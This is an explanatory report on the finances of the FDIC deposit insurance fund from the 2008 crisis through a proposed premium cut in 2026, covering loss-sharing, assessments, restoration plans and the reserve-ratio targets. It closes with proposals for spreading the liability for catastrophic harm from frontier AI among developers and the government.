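Over the four years, the reserve fell from $44.0 billion to $1.2 billion. About $27.7 billion covered losses on failed banks. The other $15.1 billion returned to the balance because failures were fewer or less costly than the FDIC had expected. If the agency had known in December 2009 what it knew four years later, it would have reported a balance of about minus $6 billion instead of minus $20.9 billion.

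In 2013 the FDIC cut its estimate of losses from banks that had failed years earlier by $4.8 billion. Of this, $2.8 billion came from loans that performed better than expected as regional economies improved, and $1.3 billion came from legal claims, settlements and tax refunds, which the FDIC does not count until it has the cash.

The FDIC had kept the fees it charged for guaranteeing bank debt separate from the fund. It added $2.6 billion of them to the fund's revenue in 2011 and the remaining $5.9 billion when the guarantee program expired at the end of 2012. Unlike premiums, which surviving banks had to pay, these fees came from banks and holding companies that chose to buy the guarantee. The $8.5 billion was also partly luck, because all insured banks would have had to pay if the program had lost money.

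The fund also made money on the Citigroup securities it had received in 2009. The FDIC had recorded them at $1.96 billion, collected almost $180 million a year on them, and sold them in September 2013 for $2.42 billion.

The reserve ratio makes the fund's recovery in 2013 look faster than it was. From the end of 2010 to the end of 2012, deposit insurance covered non-interest-bearing accounts without limit, which added about $1.4 trillion to insured deposits at the end of 2011. When this coverage expired, insured deposits fell from $7.4 trillion to $6.0 trillion. If they had stayed at $7.4 trillion, the ratio at the end of 2013 would have been 0.64 percent instead of 0.79 percent. Almost half of that year's increase in the ratio came from the change in coverage.

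### How loss-sharing saved cash

Loss-sharing, the FDIC's promise to cover part of a buyer's later losses on a failed bank's loans, remained common after 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and the FDIC* (2015) counted such agreements in 304 of the 510 failures from 2007 through 2014.

The failed bank in the invented fund had $80 million of insured deposits and loans that the FDIC expected to sell for $50 million. Suppose borrowers owe $80 million on those loans. A buyer takes over the loans and the deposits, and the FDIC agrees to cover 80 percent of the losses. If the loans bring in $50 million, the loss is $30 million, of which the FDIC pays $24 million and the buyer $6 million. The buyer knows this and asks for $6 million in cash on the day of the sale. (This leaves aside the buyer's profit and the value of gaining the bank's customers.)

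| $ million | Loans bring in 40 | Loans bring in 50 | Loans bring in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDIC pays depositors and sells the loans** | | | |
| Paid on the day of failure | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Recovered later | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Final cost | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| **Loss-sharing** | | | |
| Paid on the day of failure | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Paid later | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Final cost | 38 | 30 | 22 |

If the forecast is right, the final cost is $30 million either way. But with loss-sharing, the fund needs only $6 million on the day of the failure instead of $80 million, and pays the rest as borrowers default. A fund with $100 million in cash could handle one such failure if it paid depositors itself, or sixteen if it shared losses and premiums arrived in time to cover the later payments.

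The Congressional Research Service wrote that loss-sharing can reduce the immediate negative impact on the fund. It clearly reduces the immediate drain on the fund's cash, but it helps the fund's balance only if the FDIC gets a better price because of the agreement.

It probably did so during the worst of the crisis. According to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, another chapter of its history of the crisis, buyers were so unsure what the loans were worth that they demanded very large discounts to take them without protection. Loss-sharing left most of that risk with the FDIC, which could bear it more easily. But only healthy insured banks could bid, since no one else is allowed to take over deposits, and this may have lowered the bids.

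Another drawback is that a buyer who bears only 20 cents of each dollar lost, or 5 cents once losses are high enough, has less reason to pursue borrowers. The FDIC stopped offering the 5-cent share in the spring of 2010. In October 2009 it had begun adding terms that let it reclaim some of a buyer's profit if losses were lower than expected, and 215 agreements contained them. In September 2010 it introduced a tiered formula to give buyers a stronger incentive to limit losses, but the formula was so complex that the FDIC used it only 27 times.

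By the end of 2013 the FDIC had paid $26.4 billion under its loss-sharing agreements and expected to pay another $12.3 billion. The expected total of $38.7 billion was lower than the $42.8 billion the FDIC had estimated two years earlier, even though it had signed more agreements since. It stopped routinely offering loss-sharing in the last quarter of 2013, when buyers no longer needed it.

### The refund and the $100 billion forecast

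In June 2013 the FDIC returned $5.9 billion of unused prepayments to 5,625 institutions, about 13 percent of the $45.7 billion it had collected. Banks had prepaid for a rate increase of 3 basis points in 2011 and 2012, which the FDIC later cancelled. That increase made up roughly a tenth of the prepayments, or about $4.5 billion, so its cancellation would by itself account for most of the refund.

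The refund did not affect the fund's balance, because the unused money had never counted as revenue. According to American Banker's *FDIC to Refund Nearly $6B in Overpaid Assessments*, FDIC staff expected the remaining cash and future income to cover the fund's obligations for the next five years.

After the prepayment, the fund's month-end liquid assets were lowest on August 31, 2013, at $34 billion. That was two months after the refund, when few banks were failing, so the figure is a poor measure of how tight cash was at the height of the crisis.

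Without the prepayment, the fund would have ended 2010 with about $6 billion in unrestricted cash and Treasury securities instead of $39.4 billion. Banks would have paid about $12.5 billion in quarterly installments during the year instead of $45.7 billion in advance. The $6 billion is more than the September 2009 forecast implied, but much less than the $16.5 billion that failures had used up in a single quarter of 2009. The fund might also have run out of cash during the year, and the FDIC would probably have needed the Treasury credit line, or at least the guarantee fees it was holding separately.

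Cash held up better than expected mainly because losses were much lower than forecast. In September 2009, Murton forecast that failures from 2009 through 2013 would cost about $100 billion. According to the FDIC's *Overview* of its crisis history, failures from 2008 through 2013 cost about $73 billion. Failures in 2008 account for $18 billion to $19 billion of that, leaving about $55 billion for the forecast period.

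The FDIC had therefore underestimated losses in every forecast from early 2008 to May 2009, and then overestimated them by about $45 billion. Its estimates were still too high in early 2012, when staff put the cost of the failures from 2008 through 2011 at $88 billion, according to American Banker's *New FDIC Board Hears More Good News About Insurance Fund*. Those banks had already closed, so the later reduction came from better recoveries on their assets rather than from fewer failures.

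When the FDIC underestimated losses, it had to keep asking banks for more money and extending its deadline. Banks got back the money they had prepaid but did not owe when it overestimated losses. A special assessment based on the $100 billion forecast would have been harder to undo, because the FDIC had no similar procedure for refunding it.

### What the premiums cost the surviving banks

From 2008 through 2013, banks paid roughly $70 billion in regular premiums and the special assessment. The failures cost the fund $73 billion, so the surviving banks covered nearly all of that loss.

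For the industry as a whole, the premiums were affordable once profits had returned.

| | Premiums ($ billion) | Industry net income ($ billion) | Premiums as a share of net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13.6 | About 86 | 16% |
| 2011 | 13.5 | 119.5 | 11% |
| 2012 | 12.4 | 141.2 | 9% |
| 2013 | 9.7 | 154.7 | 6% |

These shares somewhat overstate the burden, because banks deduct premiums before tax, while net income is an after-tax figure. The cost was also small relative to capital. The FDIC had estimated that the $5.5 billion special assessment would reduce the industry's capital by 0.2 percent. At that ratio, four years of premiums came to about 2 percent of capital.

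Premiums took a larger share of banks' income when the banks were in trouble. Hess and Rhee (2022), in *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums*, calculated that premiums were less than 5 percent of banks' net income before the crisis and almost 14 percent during it. For example, Zions Bancorporation, a large regional banking company, paid an average of $37 million a year in five profitable years between 2007 and 2014. It paid twice that, $74 million a year, from 2008 through 2010, when it lost an average of $596.5 million a year. Premiums accounted for only about an eighth of those losses.

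Hess and Rhee also tried to measure whether higher premiums reduced lending. This is difficult because a bank's premium usually rises when the bank gets riskier, and a riskier bank would probably lend less anyway. They therefore looked at premium changes that the FDIC made for all banks, such as the 7-basis-point increase in January 2009, and used confidential supervisory ratings to separate these from changes in each bank's own risk. They compared the banks with credit unions, which have a similar business but belong to a different insurance fund. Their data covered 8,151 banks and 5,534 credit unions from 2009 through 2011.

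Hess and Rhee found that banks' loan growth fell by 1.6 percent in the quarter after the FDIC raised assessment rates. After the FDIC lowered rates by 5 to 10 basis points in 2011, loan growth rose by 0.3 percent. The increase had a larger effect, 2 percent, on banks with less than $100 million in assets, which depend more on deposits. For banks with more than $10 billion, the effect was statistically insignificant. They found no consistent effect on deposit growth or on the interest rates banks paid depositors, so banks do not seem to have passed the cost on to depositors.

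The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. A bank with an assessment base of $1 billion and $700 million in loans would pay $700,000 a year for an extra 7 basis points. If the 1.6 percent means percentage points of growth, the bank would lend $11.2 million less, or 16 times the annual cost. In 2009 Nelson assumed that each dollar of lost capital would reduce lending by ten dollars, and even that was closer to an upper limit.

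Part of the measured effect may come from other differences between banks and credit unions. Credit unions are nonprofits that are mostly small and lend mainly to consumers, while many banks had large commercial real estate loans that went bad in these years. Hess and Rhee addressed this by comparing only small institutions and by reweighting the sample to give the two groups similar assets and loans. The results held up. But their main sample starts in the same quarter as the rate increase, so it contains little evidence on whether the two groups' lending moved together before then.

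Hess and Rhee believed theirs was the first study to document this effect in a large sample of US banks. They cited an earlier study, Pennacchi (2005), which used data on 42 banks and found that risk-based premiums amplify the business cycle less than risk-based capital requirements do. Neither study shows what the emergency levies of 2009 cost. Hess and Rhee left out the special assessment because the FDIC had announced it along with other changes. They did not estimate the effect of the prepayment, or whether higher premiums caused more banks to fail, which was one of the industry's main warnings in 2009.

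### Did the prepayment come from idle cash?

The FDIC had predicted that banks would pay most of the $45.7 billion prepayment from spare cash and that the prepayment would hardly affect lending. In its history of the crisis, the FDIC defended this prediction by pointing out that at the end of 2009, even after the prepayment, cash and balances at other institutions averaged 8.0 percent of banks' assets, compared with 5.0 percent from 2003 through 2007.

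This is good evidence that the typical bank had enough cash to pay. It is weaker evidence about lending, because some banks may have been short of cash even if the average was high, and because a bank that holds extra cash in a crisis in case depositors withdraw their money may lend less to replace what it prepaid.

Loans did fall as a share of the industry's assets. At the end of 2005 they made up 61.8 percent, four years later 55.6 percent, and in March 2015 only 53.0 percent. But the decline began years before the prepayment and continued for almost two years after the refund, so something else must have caused most of it. Weak demand for loans and stricter lending standards are more likely explanations.

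One way to test whether the prepayment reduced lending would be to compare banks that prepaid but had different amounts of spare cash. This would be fairer than comparing banks that prepaid with those the FDIC exempted. Most of the exempt banks were in poor condition and would probably have cut their lending anyway, so comparing against them might make the prepayment look harmless even if it was not.

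The findings of Hess and Rhee are consistent with the FDIC's view, because a higher premium rate has a lasting effect on the cost of deposits, while the prepayment took cash that was earning most banks almost nothing. The FDIC's prediction is probably right for most banks, given how much cash they held and how low interest rates were. It is much less certain for the nearly 200 small banks whose prepayment equaled at least a quarter of their cash.

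### Paying for other banks' failures

A failed bank stops paying premiums when it causes a loss. The remaining banks, including careful ones that avoided the loans that ruined the others, have to cover that loss. Each pays more because fewer banks are left to share the cost.

Risk-based premiums could solve this problem by charging risky banks more before they fail, but the rates were far too low. According to Hess and Rhee, no FDIC rate schedule since 1993 has gone above 77.5 basis points. At that rate, the failed bank in the invented fund would have paid $620,000 a year on its $80 million of deposits and needed 48 years to cover the $30 million loss it caused.

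Risky members of an insurance pool should cover their losses as a group, even though each member need not cover its own. For banks like this one, a rate of 77.5 basis points covers the group's losses only if about 2 percent or fewer of them fail each year. At the start of 2011, almost 900 banks were on the FDIC's problem list, and 92 banks failed that year. If nearly all of those came from the list, about one in ten problem banks failed. Charging such banks the full expected cost during the crisis would have pushed many more of them into failure, so the FDIC would have had to collect the money before the crisis.

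Premiums had mostly not reflected risk, because the law exempted most banks from paying them until 2006, and the uniform increase of 2009 then fell proportionally hardest on the safest banks. Small banks had another complaint. Until April 2011, those with less than $10 billion in assets held about 20 percent of the industry's assets but paid about 30 percent of premiums. The FDIC then began charging banks on assets minus capital instead of on deposits, a change Congress had required, and the small banks' share of premiums fell to about 20 percent.

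The usual reply is that careful banks benefit from deposit insurance too. Depositors cannot easily tell which banks are careful, so without insurance, the failure of one bank might lead them to withdraw money from others or demand higher interest. A careful bank with $1 billion of deposits and a premium rate of 14 basis points pays $1.4 million a year. It comes out ahead if insurance lowers the interest rate it pays depositors by more than 0.14 percentage points. In 2009, that rate could easily have risen by more than this without insurance.

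Some survivors benefited more directly. They bought failed banks, gained their customers, and had the FDIC cover most of the losses on the loans.

This reply shows that careful banks are probably better off with deposit insurance, but not that they pay a fair share. Risky banks benefit even more, since uninsured depositors would have demanded much higher interest from them or left. The benefit also comes largely from the government's promise to depositors rather than from the fund. A careful bank could accept that it should pay for this promise and still object that it paid too much because the FDIC had undercharged the failed banks while they could still pay.

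## 2010–2026: Later deadlines, a surcharge on large banks and a second shortfall

Congress raised the fund's legal minimum while its balance was still negative. The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which became law on July 21, 2010, increased the minimum reserve ratio from 1.15 to 1.35 percent and gave the FDIC until September 30, 2020, to reach it. The increase equaled $12 billion on the $6.0 trillion of insured deposits at the end of 2013, more than twice what the 2009 special assessment had raised.

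Dodd-Frank also removed the limits on the fund's growth. The FDIC no longer had to pay banks half of the amount above 1.35 percent, and it alone could decide whether to pay dividends when the ratio exceeded 1.5 percent. It suspended them indefinitely.

### Four deadlines in two years

The FDIC amended its restoration plan in October 2010 to match the new law, giving the plan its fourth deadline in about two years.

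| Adopted | Deadline | Required ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | End of 2013 (five years) | 1.15% | Five years was the normal limit under the 2005 law |
| February 2009 | End of 2015 (seven years) | 1.15% | The FDIC found "extraordinary circumstances": heavy bank losses and the prospect of a long recession |
| September 2009 | End of 2016 (eight years) | 1.15% | Congress had raised the normal limit to eight years in May |
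| October 2010 | September 30, 2020 | 1.35% | Dodd-Frank set a higher minimum and a new date |

At the same time, the FDIC dropped the 3-basis-point increase it had planned for January 2011. According to the FDIC's history of the crisis, it did so because bank earnings were still under stress and it now had more time.

The higher minimum came with lower premiums because the fund had more time to reach it. The ratio was minus 0.12 percent at the end of 2010. It would have had to rise by 21 basis points a year to reach 1.15 percent by the end of 2016, but only 15 a year to reach 1.35 percent by September 2020.

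The ratio passed 1.15 percent in the second quarter of 2016, two and a half years after the first deadline, six months after the second and six months before the third. In September 2009, Murton had expected it to take until late 2018 if rates stayed the same. It got there more than two years sooner, largely because bank failures cost about $45 billion less than Murton had forecast.

### The surcharge on large banks

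Large and small banks had argued in 2009 over who should refill the fund. In Dodd-Frank, Congress made large banks pay for raising the minimum from 1.15 to 1.35 percent by directing the FDIC to offset the effect of the increase on banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

The FDIC did this with a surcharge that began in the third quarter of 2016. Each large bank paid an extra 4.5 basis points a year on the part of its assessment base above $10 billion. The assessment base was by then a bank's assets minus its tangible equity. Banks with the same owner had to adjust the $10 billion figure.

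For example, a large bank with an assessment base of $50 billion and no affiliated banks paid the surcharge on $40 billion, which came to $18 million a year, or $4.5 million a quarter. One with a base of $12 billion paid on only $2 billion and owed $900,000 a year. Because of the $10 billion deduction, a bank that grew slightly past that size did not suddenly face a large bill.

Regular premium rates fell in the same quarter, because the FDIC had scheduled a cut for when the ratio passed 1.15 percent. Small banks therefore paid less than before, while large banks paid a lower regular rate plus the surcharge.

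Small banks still helped to raise the ratio from 1.15 to 1.35 percent through their regular premiums, and the FDIC promised them credits for that contribution. It would deduct the credits from their later premiums once the ratio was at least 1.38 percent. That margin of 3 basis points above the minimum made the credits less likely to push the fund back below it, a safeguard that the 2007 credits lacked.

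More money was at stake than in the 2009 dispute. Small banks were paying about 20 percent of regular premiums, so without the offset they would have covered roughly $2.4 billion of a $12 billion increase. Changing the base for the 2009 special assessment had shifted only about $330 million of the cost from small banks to large ones. But large banks were now much more profitable, and the FDIC spread the cost over several years.

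If the ratio had still been below 1.35 percent at the end of 2018, large banks would have had to pay the remaining shortfall in one charge in March 2019. The charge was unnecessary because the ratio passed 1.35 percent in the third quarter of 2018, two years ahead of the legal deadline. By then, the bank with the $50 billion base had paid nine quarterly surcharges, or $40.5 million in total if its base stayed the same.

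### The 2 percent target

The legal minimum is lower than the FDIC's own long-term target of 2 percent, which comes from a simulation of the years 1950 to 2010. The agency combined the fund's actual losses with simulated investment income and varied banks' premiums and dividends to find how large the fund would have had to be to stay positive without raising rates during a crisis. Moderate, steady premiums would have been enough only if the ratio had been about 2 percent before the 2008 crisis and, as Felton notes, more than 2.25 percent before the crisis of the late 1980s. By this calculation, 2 percent would have been too little in the earlier crisis, so the FDIC calls its target a minimum. The simulation also covers only two crises, and a future one could be worse than both. The board first set the 2 percent target for 2011 and has kept it since, although the actual ratio has never reached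 it.

### The shortfall of 2020

The fund stayed above its new minimum for less than two years. During the first half of 2020, the government and the Federal Reserve responded to the COVID-19 pandemic with spending and monetary stimulus, and much of the money ended up in insured accounts. Insured deposits grew faster than the fund, which pushed the ratio below 1.35 percent by June 30, according to Mitchell's (2025) *Restoration Plan Semiannual Update* to the FDIC's board.

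The board adopted a new restoration plan on September 15, 2020, two weeks before the Dodd-Frank deadline. The fund had reached the required minimum two years early but had fallen below it again by the deadline. The new plan gave the fund eight years, until September 30, 2028, to return to the minimum and left premium rates unchanged.

In June 2022, staff projections showed that the ratio might not reach 1.35 percent in time. The board amended the plan and proposed raising every bank's rate by 2 basis points, and the increase took effect on January 1, 2023. A bank with an assessment base of $2 billion would pay an extra $400,000 a year. Five banks failed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Felton put the cost to the fund at $18.8 billion. That figure excludes the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which the FDIC recovered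 through a separate special assessment.

The following figures come from Gentry (2025), *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*. The premiums for 2023 include the special assessment, which the FDIC recorded all at once although banks paid it over eight quarters.

| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular premiums and special assessment | 8.3 | 33.2 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
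| Earnings on Treasury securities | −1.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Running costs | −1.9 | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Insurance losses (negative) or downward revisions (positive) | 0.1 | −41.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| **Change in balance** | 5.1 | −6.4 | 15.3 | 16.8 |
| **Balance at end** | 128.2 | 121.8 | 137.1 | 153.9 |

The fund booked $41.0 billion of losses in 2023, but its balance fell by only $6.4 billion because other banks had to cover the cost of the uninsured deposits through a special assessment. In 2024 and 2025, the FDIC lowered its estimate of that cost and reduced the assessment by the same amount, so lower revenue offset much of the gain from lower losses. Regular premiums were $12.9 billion in 2024 and $12.4 billion in 2025.

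In May 2025 Mitchell expected the ratio to reach 1.35 percent by the end of the year. It had reached 1.36 percent by June 30, more than three years before the deadline, and the FDIC's second restoration plan ended.

Slow deposit growth helped the ratio recover. Insured deposits grew by 0.5 percent in 2024, compared with an average of 4.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. If they had grown at that average rate between June 2024 and June 2025, the ratio would have been about 1.31 percent with the same fund balance, and the plan would still have been in force.

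### Losses and growth

The law requires the same kind of plan whether the ratio falls because the fund has lost money or because it has more deposits to insure. Suppose the invented fund now has $108 million and insures $8 billion of deposits, which puts it at the 1.35 percent minimum. Its members' combined assessment base is $11 billion. Either a loss or growth in insured deposits could lower the ratio to 1.20 percent.

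| | Fund loses $12 million | Insured deposits grow by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fund balance | $96 million | $108 million |
| Insured deposits | $8 billion | $9 billion |
| Reserve ratio | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Needed to return to 1.35% | $12 million | $13.5 million |
| Assessment base | $11 billion | $12 billion |
| Rate that closes the gap in one year | 10.9 basis points | 11.3 basis points |

The members owe about the same in both cases, but their finances are probably very different. A fund usually loses money because banks are failing. More failures may follow, and the surviving banks may have little income to pay with. When deposits grow, the fund loses nothing and the members may be doing well, so they can afford to pay at once or to wait.

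The FDIC acted accordingly. In the first crisis, it raised rates by 7 basis points within three months of adopting a plan, while banks were losing money. After the 2020 shortfall, it kept rates unchanged for more than two years and then raised them by 2 basis points.

Deposit growth still matters, because the fund has more deposits to protect with the same money. How much the risk increases depends on what banks do with the new deposits. Balances at the Federal Reserve are safe, but long-term bonds can lose much of their value if interest rates rise, and loans can default. The reserve ratio falls by the same amount whichever of these a bank chooses.

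Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, questioned whether insured deposits were the right measure of the fund's exposure. In *Statement on the Deposit Insurance Fund Restoration Plan Semiannual Update* (Hill, 2025), he suggested comparing the fund with the assessment base instead. Banks already pay premiums on that base, which is roughly their total liabilities. The law allows the change if the FDIC converts the 1.35 percent minimum to a comparable percentage of that base.

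This would make the ratio more stable in some situations. When frightened savers move money from uninsured to insured accounts, insured deposits rise but banks' total liabilities do not. A change in coverage, like the one at the end of 2012, also affects insured deposits but not total liabilities. But the new measure would probably not have prevented the shortfall of 2020, because deposits from stimulus payments increased total liabilities too.

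### The fund in 2026

At the end of 2025, the fund's balance was $153.9 billion and the reserve ratio was 1.42 percent. The fund had $127.2 billion in liquid assets, and its reserve for expected failures was only $65 million. The ratio rose to 1.43 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the FDIC, and to 1.48 percent in the second, according to an agency release reposted by Compliance Alliance.

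Some of the second-quarter increase in the ratio came from a fall in insured deposits. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that domestic deposits grew by $142.7 billion, while estimated uninsured deposits grew by $317.4 billion. Insured deposits must therefore have shrunk by about $175 billion, which alone would account for about 2 of the 5 basis points.

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's three-member board voted unanimously to propose lower premiums. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, the proposal had three main parts:

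- Small banks' rates would fall by 2 basis points, which would reverse the increase of 2023 and save them about $917 million a year.
- Large banks' rates would fall by 1 basis point, and each bank could earn up to 1 more by preparing for its own possible failure. If all of them earned the full discount, they would save about $3.4 billion a year.
- The line between small and large banks would move from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, which would reclassify 76 banks as small.

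A large bank would earn half of the discount by showing that it could put the documents a bidder needs into an online data room within 48 hours, and the other half by agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to its deposit and loan data. Better information may attract more buyers when a bank fails suddenly, which is a good reason to offer the discount. But the fund would lose premium income immediately and would benefit only if a participating bank failed.

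The FDIC estimated that the whole package would save banks $4 billion a year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). That is about a third of their regular premiums. Comments were due by August 31, 2026, and the FDIC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December.

On November 17, the board also unanimously approved a notice on the fund's long-term target for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026). The notice most likely kept the target at 2 percent, because the FDIC can change it only by proposing a rule and inviting comments.

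### Should banks pay less in good years?

Hill, by then the FDIC's chairman, justified the proposed cut by pointing to the progress in restoring the fund since 2020. The FDIC had raised rates in 2023 to meet a deadline, which it met three years early. The reserve ratio in the first quarter of 2026 was the highest in at least 20 years, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The American Bankers Association welcomed the proposal and said premiums should reflect what the FDIC needs to maintain a stable fund.

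The fund also depends less on premiums than it did a few years ago. In 2025 it earned $4.8 billion on its Treasury securities, twice its running costs. If premiums had been $4 billion lower that year, the balance would still have grown by almost $13 billion. Banks could have used that $4 billion to lend or to build up capital, which also protects the fund.

Under the old dividend rule, banks would have received about $7 billion if the ratio had ended a year at 1.48 percent, with about $10.8 trillion of insured deposits. The proposal would give them much less, and the FDIC could reverse it by raising rates again.

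The main argument against the cut is that banks can best afford premiums in good years. The industry earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, regular premiums of about $12 billion a year take a little over 3 percent of net income, compared with 16 percent in 2010. Most banks would hardly notice a saving of $4 billion now, though it would have mattered a great deal in 2009.

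Felton argued in November 2025, seven months before the proposal, that banks pay for a larger fund while they are profitable, and in return the FDIC is less likely to need higher rates, special assessments or Treasury loans during a crisis. A cut now makes a later increase more likely. When the FDIC consulted bankers in September 2010, they uniformly asked for steady, predictable premiums, and they objected to high rates during crises.

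It would also delay the 2 percent target by many years. Suppose that insured deposits grow by 4.5 percent a year, the fund earns 3.1 percent interest on its balance, as in 2025, and premiums and running costs grow in line with deposits. Suppose failures also cost about $0.7 billion a year at first, as Mitchell projected for the period to 2029. The ratio would then rise from 1.48 to 2 percent in about 9 years with regular premiums at their 2025 level, or about 22 years with $4 billion a year less. Felton counted two severe banking crises in the past 40 years, so another could easily come before the ratio reached 2 percent.

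The experience of 2008 and 2009 gives some idea of how well the present fund would cover losses in a similar crisis. The following estimates change only the reserve ratio at the end of 2007 and keep the losses, premiums and special assessment that actually followed. They leave out interest on the additional money.

| Reserve ratio at the end of 2007 | Balance at the end of 2007 ($ billion) | Balance at the end of 2009 ($ billion) |
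|---|---|---|
| 1.22% (actual) | 52.4 | −20.9 |
| 1.35% (today's minimum) | 57.9 | −15.4 |
| 1.48% (June 2026) | 63.5 | −9.8 |
| 2.00% (the FDIC's target) | 85.8 | +12.5 |

A fund with today's ratio would still have fallen below zero. At 2 percent, it would have stayed positive even without the $5.5 billion special assessment and the rate increases of 2009, which brought in roughly another $5 billion. It would have had only about $2 billion to spare, so the 2 percent target looks about right for a crisis of that size.

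Supporters of the cut can reasonably reply that the FDIC set aside about $15 billion more at the end of 2009 than it turned out to need. If it had known this, it would have reported a positive balance of about $5 billion for a fund that started at 1.48 percent. But nobody knew this at the time, so the FDIC had to act on the figures it had.

A smaller shock than 2008 could bring the ratio back below its legal minimum of 1.35 percent. In June 2026 the fund held about $14 billion more than it needed to meet that minimum, which is less than the 2023 failures cost it. The ratio would also fall below the minimum, to 1.34 percent, if insured deposits grew by 10.8 percent, as they did in 2008, while the fund's balance stayed the same. The FDIC would then need a third restoration plan and might have to raise the rates it had just cut.

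Current conditions are weak evidence that such a shock is unlikely. EconoTimes reported that 39 banks were on the FDIC's problem list in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9 percent of insured banks. The share was almost the same at the end of 2007, just before the crisis, and the FDIC's reserve for expected failures was tiny then, as it is now.

Another reason for caution emerged after the board's vote. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.44 to 5.29 percent in the third quarter, and banks' unrealized losses on securities grew from $326.7 billion to $486 billion. Those losses are about three times the fund's balance, but they are not a forecast of what failures will cost, because a bank that can hold its bonds until they mature need not suffer the loss. The danger is that depositors withdraw so much money that the bank has to sell them.

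The case for waiting to cut premiums is stronger. A cut would not endanger the fund in an ordinary year, since the ratio would still rise slowly, but keeping the present rates would do banks little harm. The FDIC's existing rules provide for lower rates only when the ratio exceeds 2 percent, and again when it exceeds 2.5 percent. If the board still considers 2 percent necessary to survive another crisis like the last one, it has no clear reason to cut premiums at 1.48 percent. If it thinks a smaller fund is enough, it could propose a lower target and explain which losses it no longer expects the fund to absorb.

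## 2024–2026: Proposals to pool the cost of AI catastrophes

The FDIC can spread the cost of a failed bank over more than 4,000 insured institutions. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and any one of these companies might cause more damage than it could pay for. Since 2024, researchers and insurance specialists have proposed several ways to share the cost of such damage among developers, insurers and the government. Some would collect money in advance, as the FDIC does, and others would charge the surviving developers after a catastrophe.

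### More damage than one developer can pay for

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that a large enough catastrophe would leave any AI developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes. Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Katrina's damage was 1.7 times what bank failures cost the FDIC from 2008 through 2013, and the pandemic's cost was more than 200 times the FDIC's.

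Insurance would cover very little of such a loss, according to Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026). OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million in coverage, and specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

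If a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, its victims go without full compensation, and the developer has too little reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a developer can pay at most $40 billion, and its model might cause $100 billion of damage. A safety measure that lowers the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million to society but only $40 million to the developer, because the other $60 billion of damage would fall on the victims. If the measure costs $70 million, the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

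Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that spends more on safety may fall behind its rivals, and the companies that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

### Charging the rivals

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when a frontier AI developer is at fault for a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on state guaranty associations, which charge surviving insurers when an insolvent insurer cannot pay its policyholders.

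Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula based on each company's computing power, model size and AI revenue, and compares it to the FDIC's formula for premiums. If four rivals have to cover $60 billion and the formula assigns them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the risk, they owe $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

The safety measure in the example would then save the rivals $60 million in expected payments, so they would gain by contributing $30 million or slightly more toward its cost, enough to make the measure worthwhile for the developer. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on common practices and audits, and perhaps insure one another. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules.

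The comparison with the FDIC is only partly right. The FDIC's formula includes capital and supervisory ratings, which partly reflect how well a bank is run. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. A careful company and a reckless one of the same size would owe the same share, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by taking more care. The FDIC also collects most of its money before banks fail, while under Friedman's plan developers would pay nothing until after a catastrophe.

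### Charging developers in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers in advance for the coverage. Any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would cause, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed regularly on how likely those disasters are.

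Suppose the agency puts the cost of a disaster at $500 billion and the experts think a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $500 million. If the experts thought the chance was 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $50 million.

Developers would have an interest in reporting low risks. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30 percent choose "1 in 1,000" when respondents expected only 20 percent to do so, those who chose it earn a bonus. Under certain assumptions, people then do best by reporting what they believe. Trout would also exclude a developer's answers when calculating its own fee and make sure that most respondents are independent experts.

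This may produce honest answers, but they can still be wrong. The FDIC had decades of data on bank failures and no obvious reason to mislead its own board, yet its September 2009 forecast was about $45 billion too high. Experts on AI disasters have no such record to learn from, and if their probability estimate is off by a factor of ten, the fee will be too.

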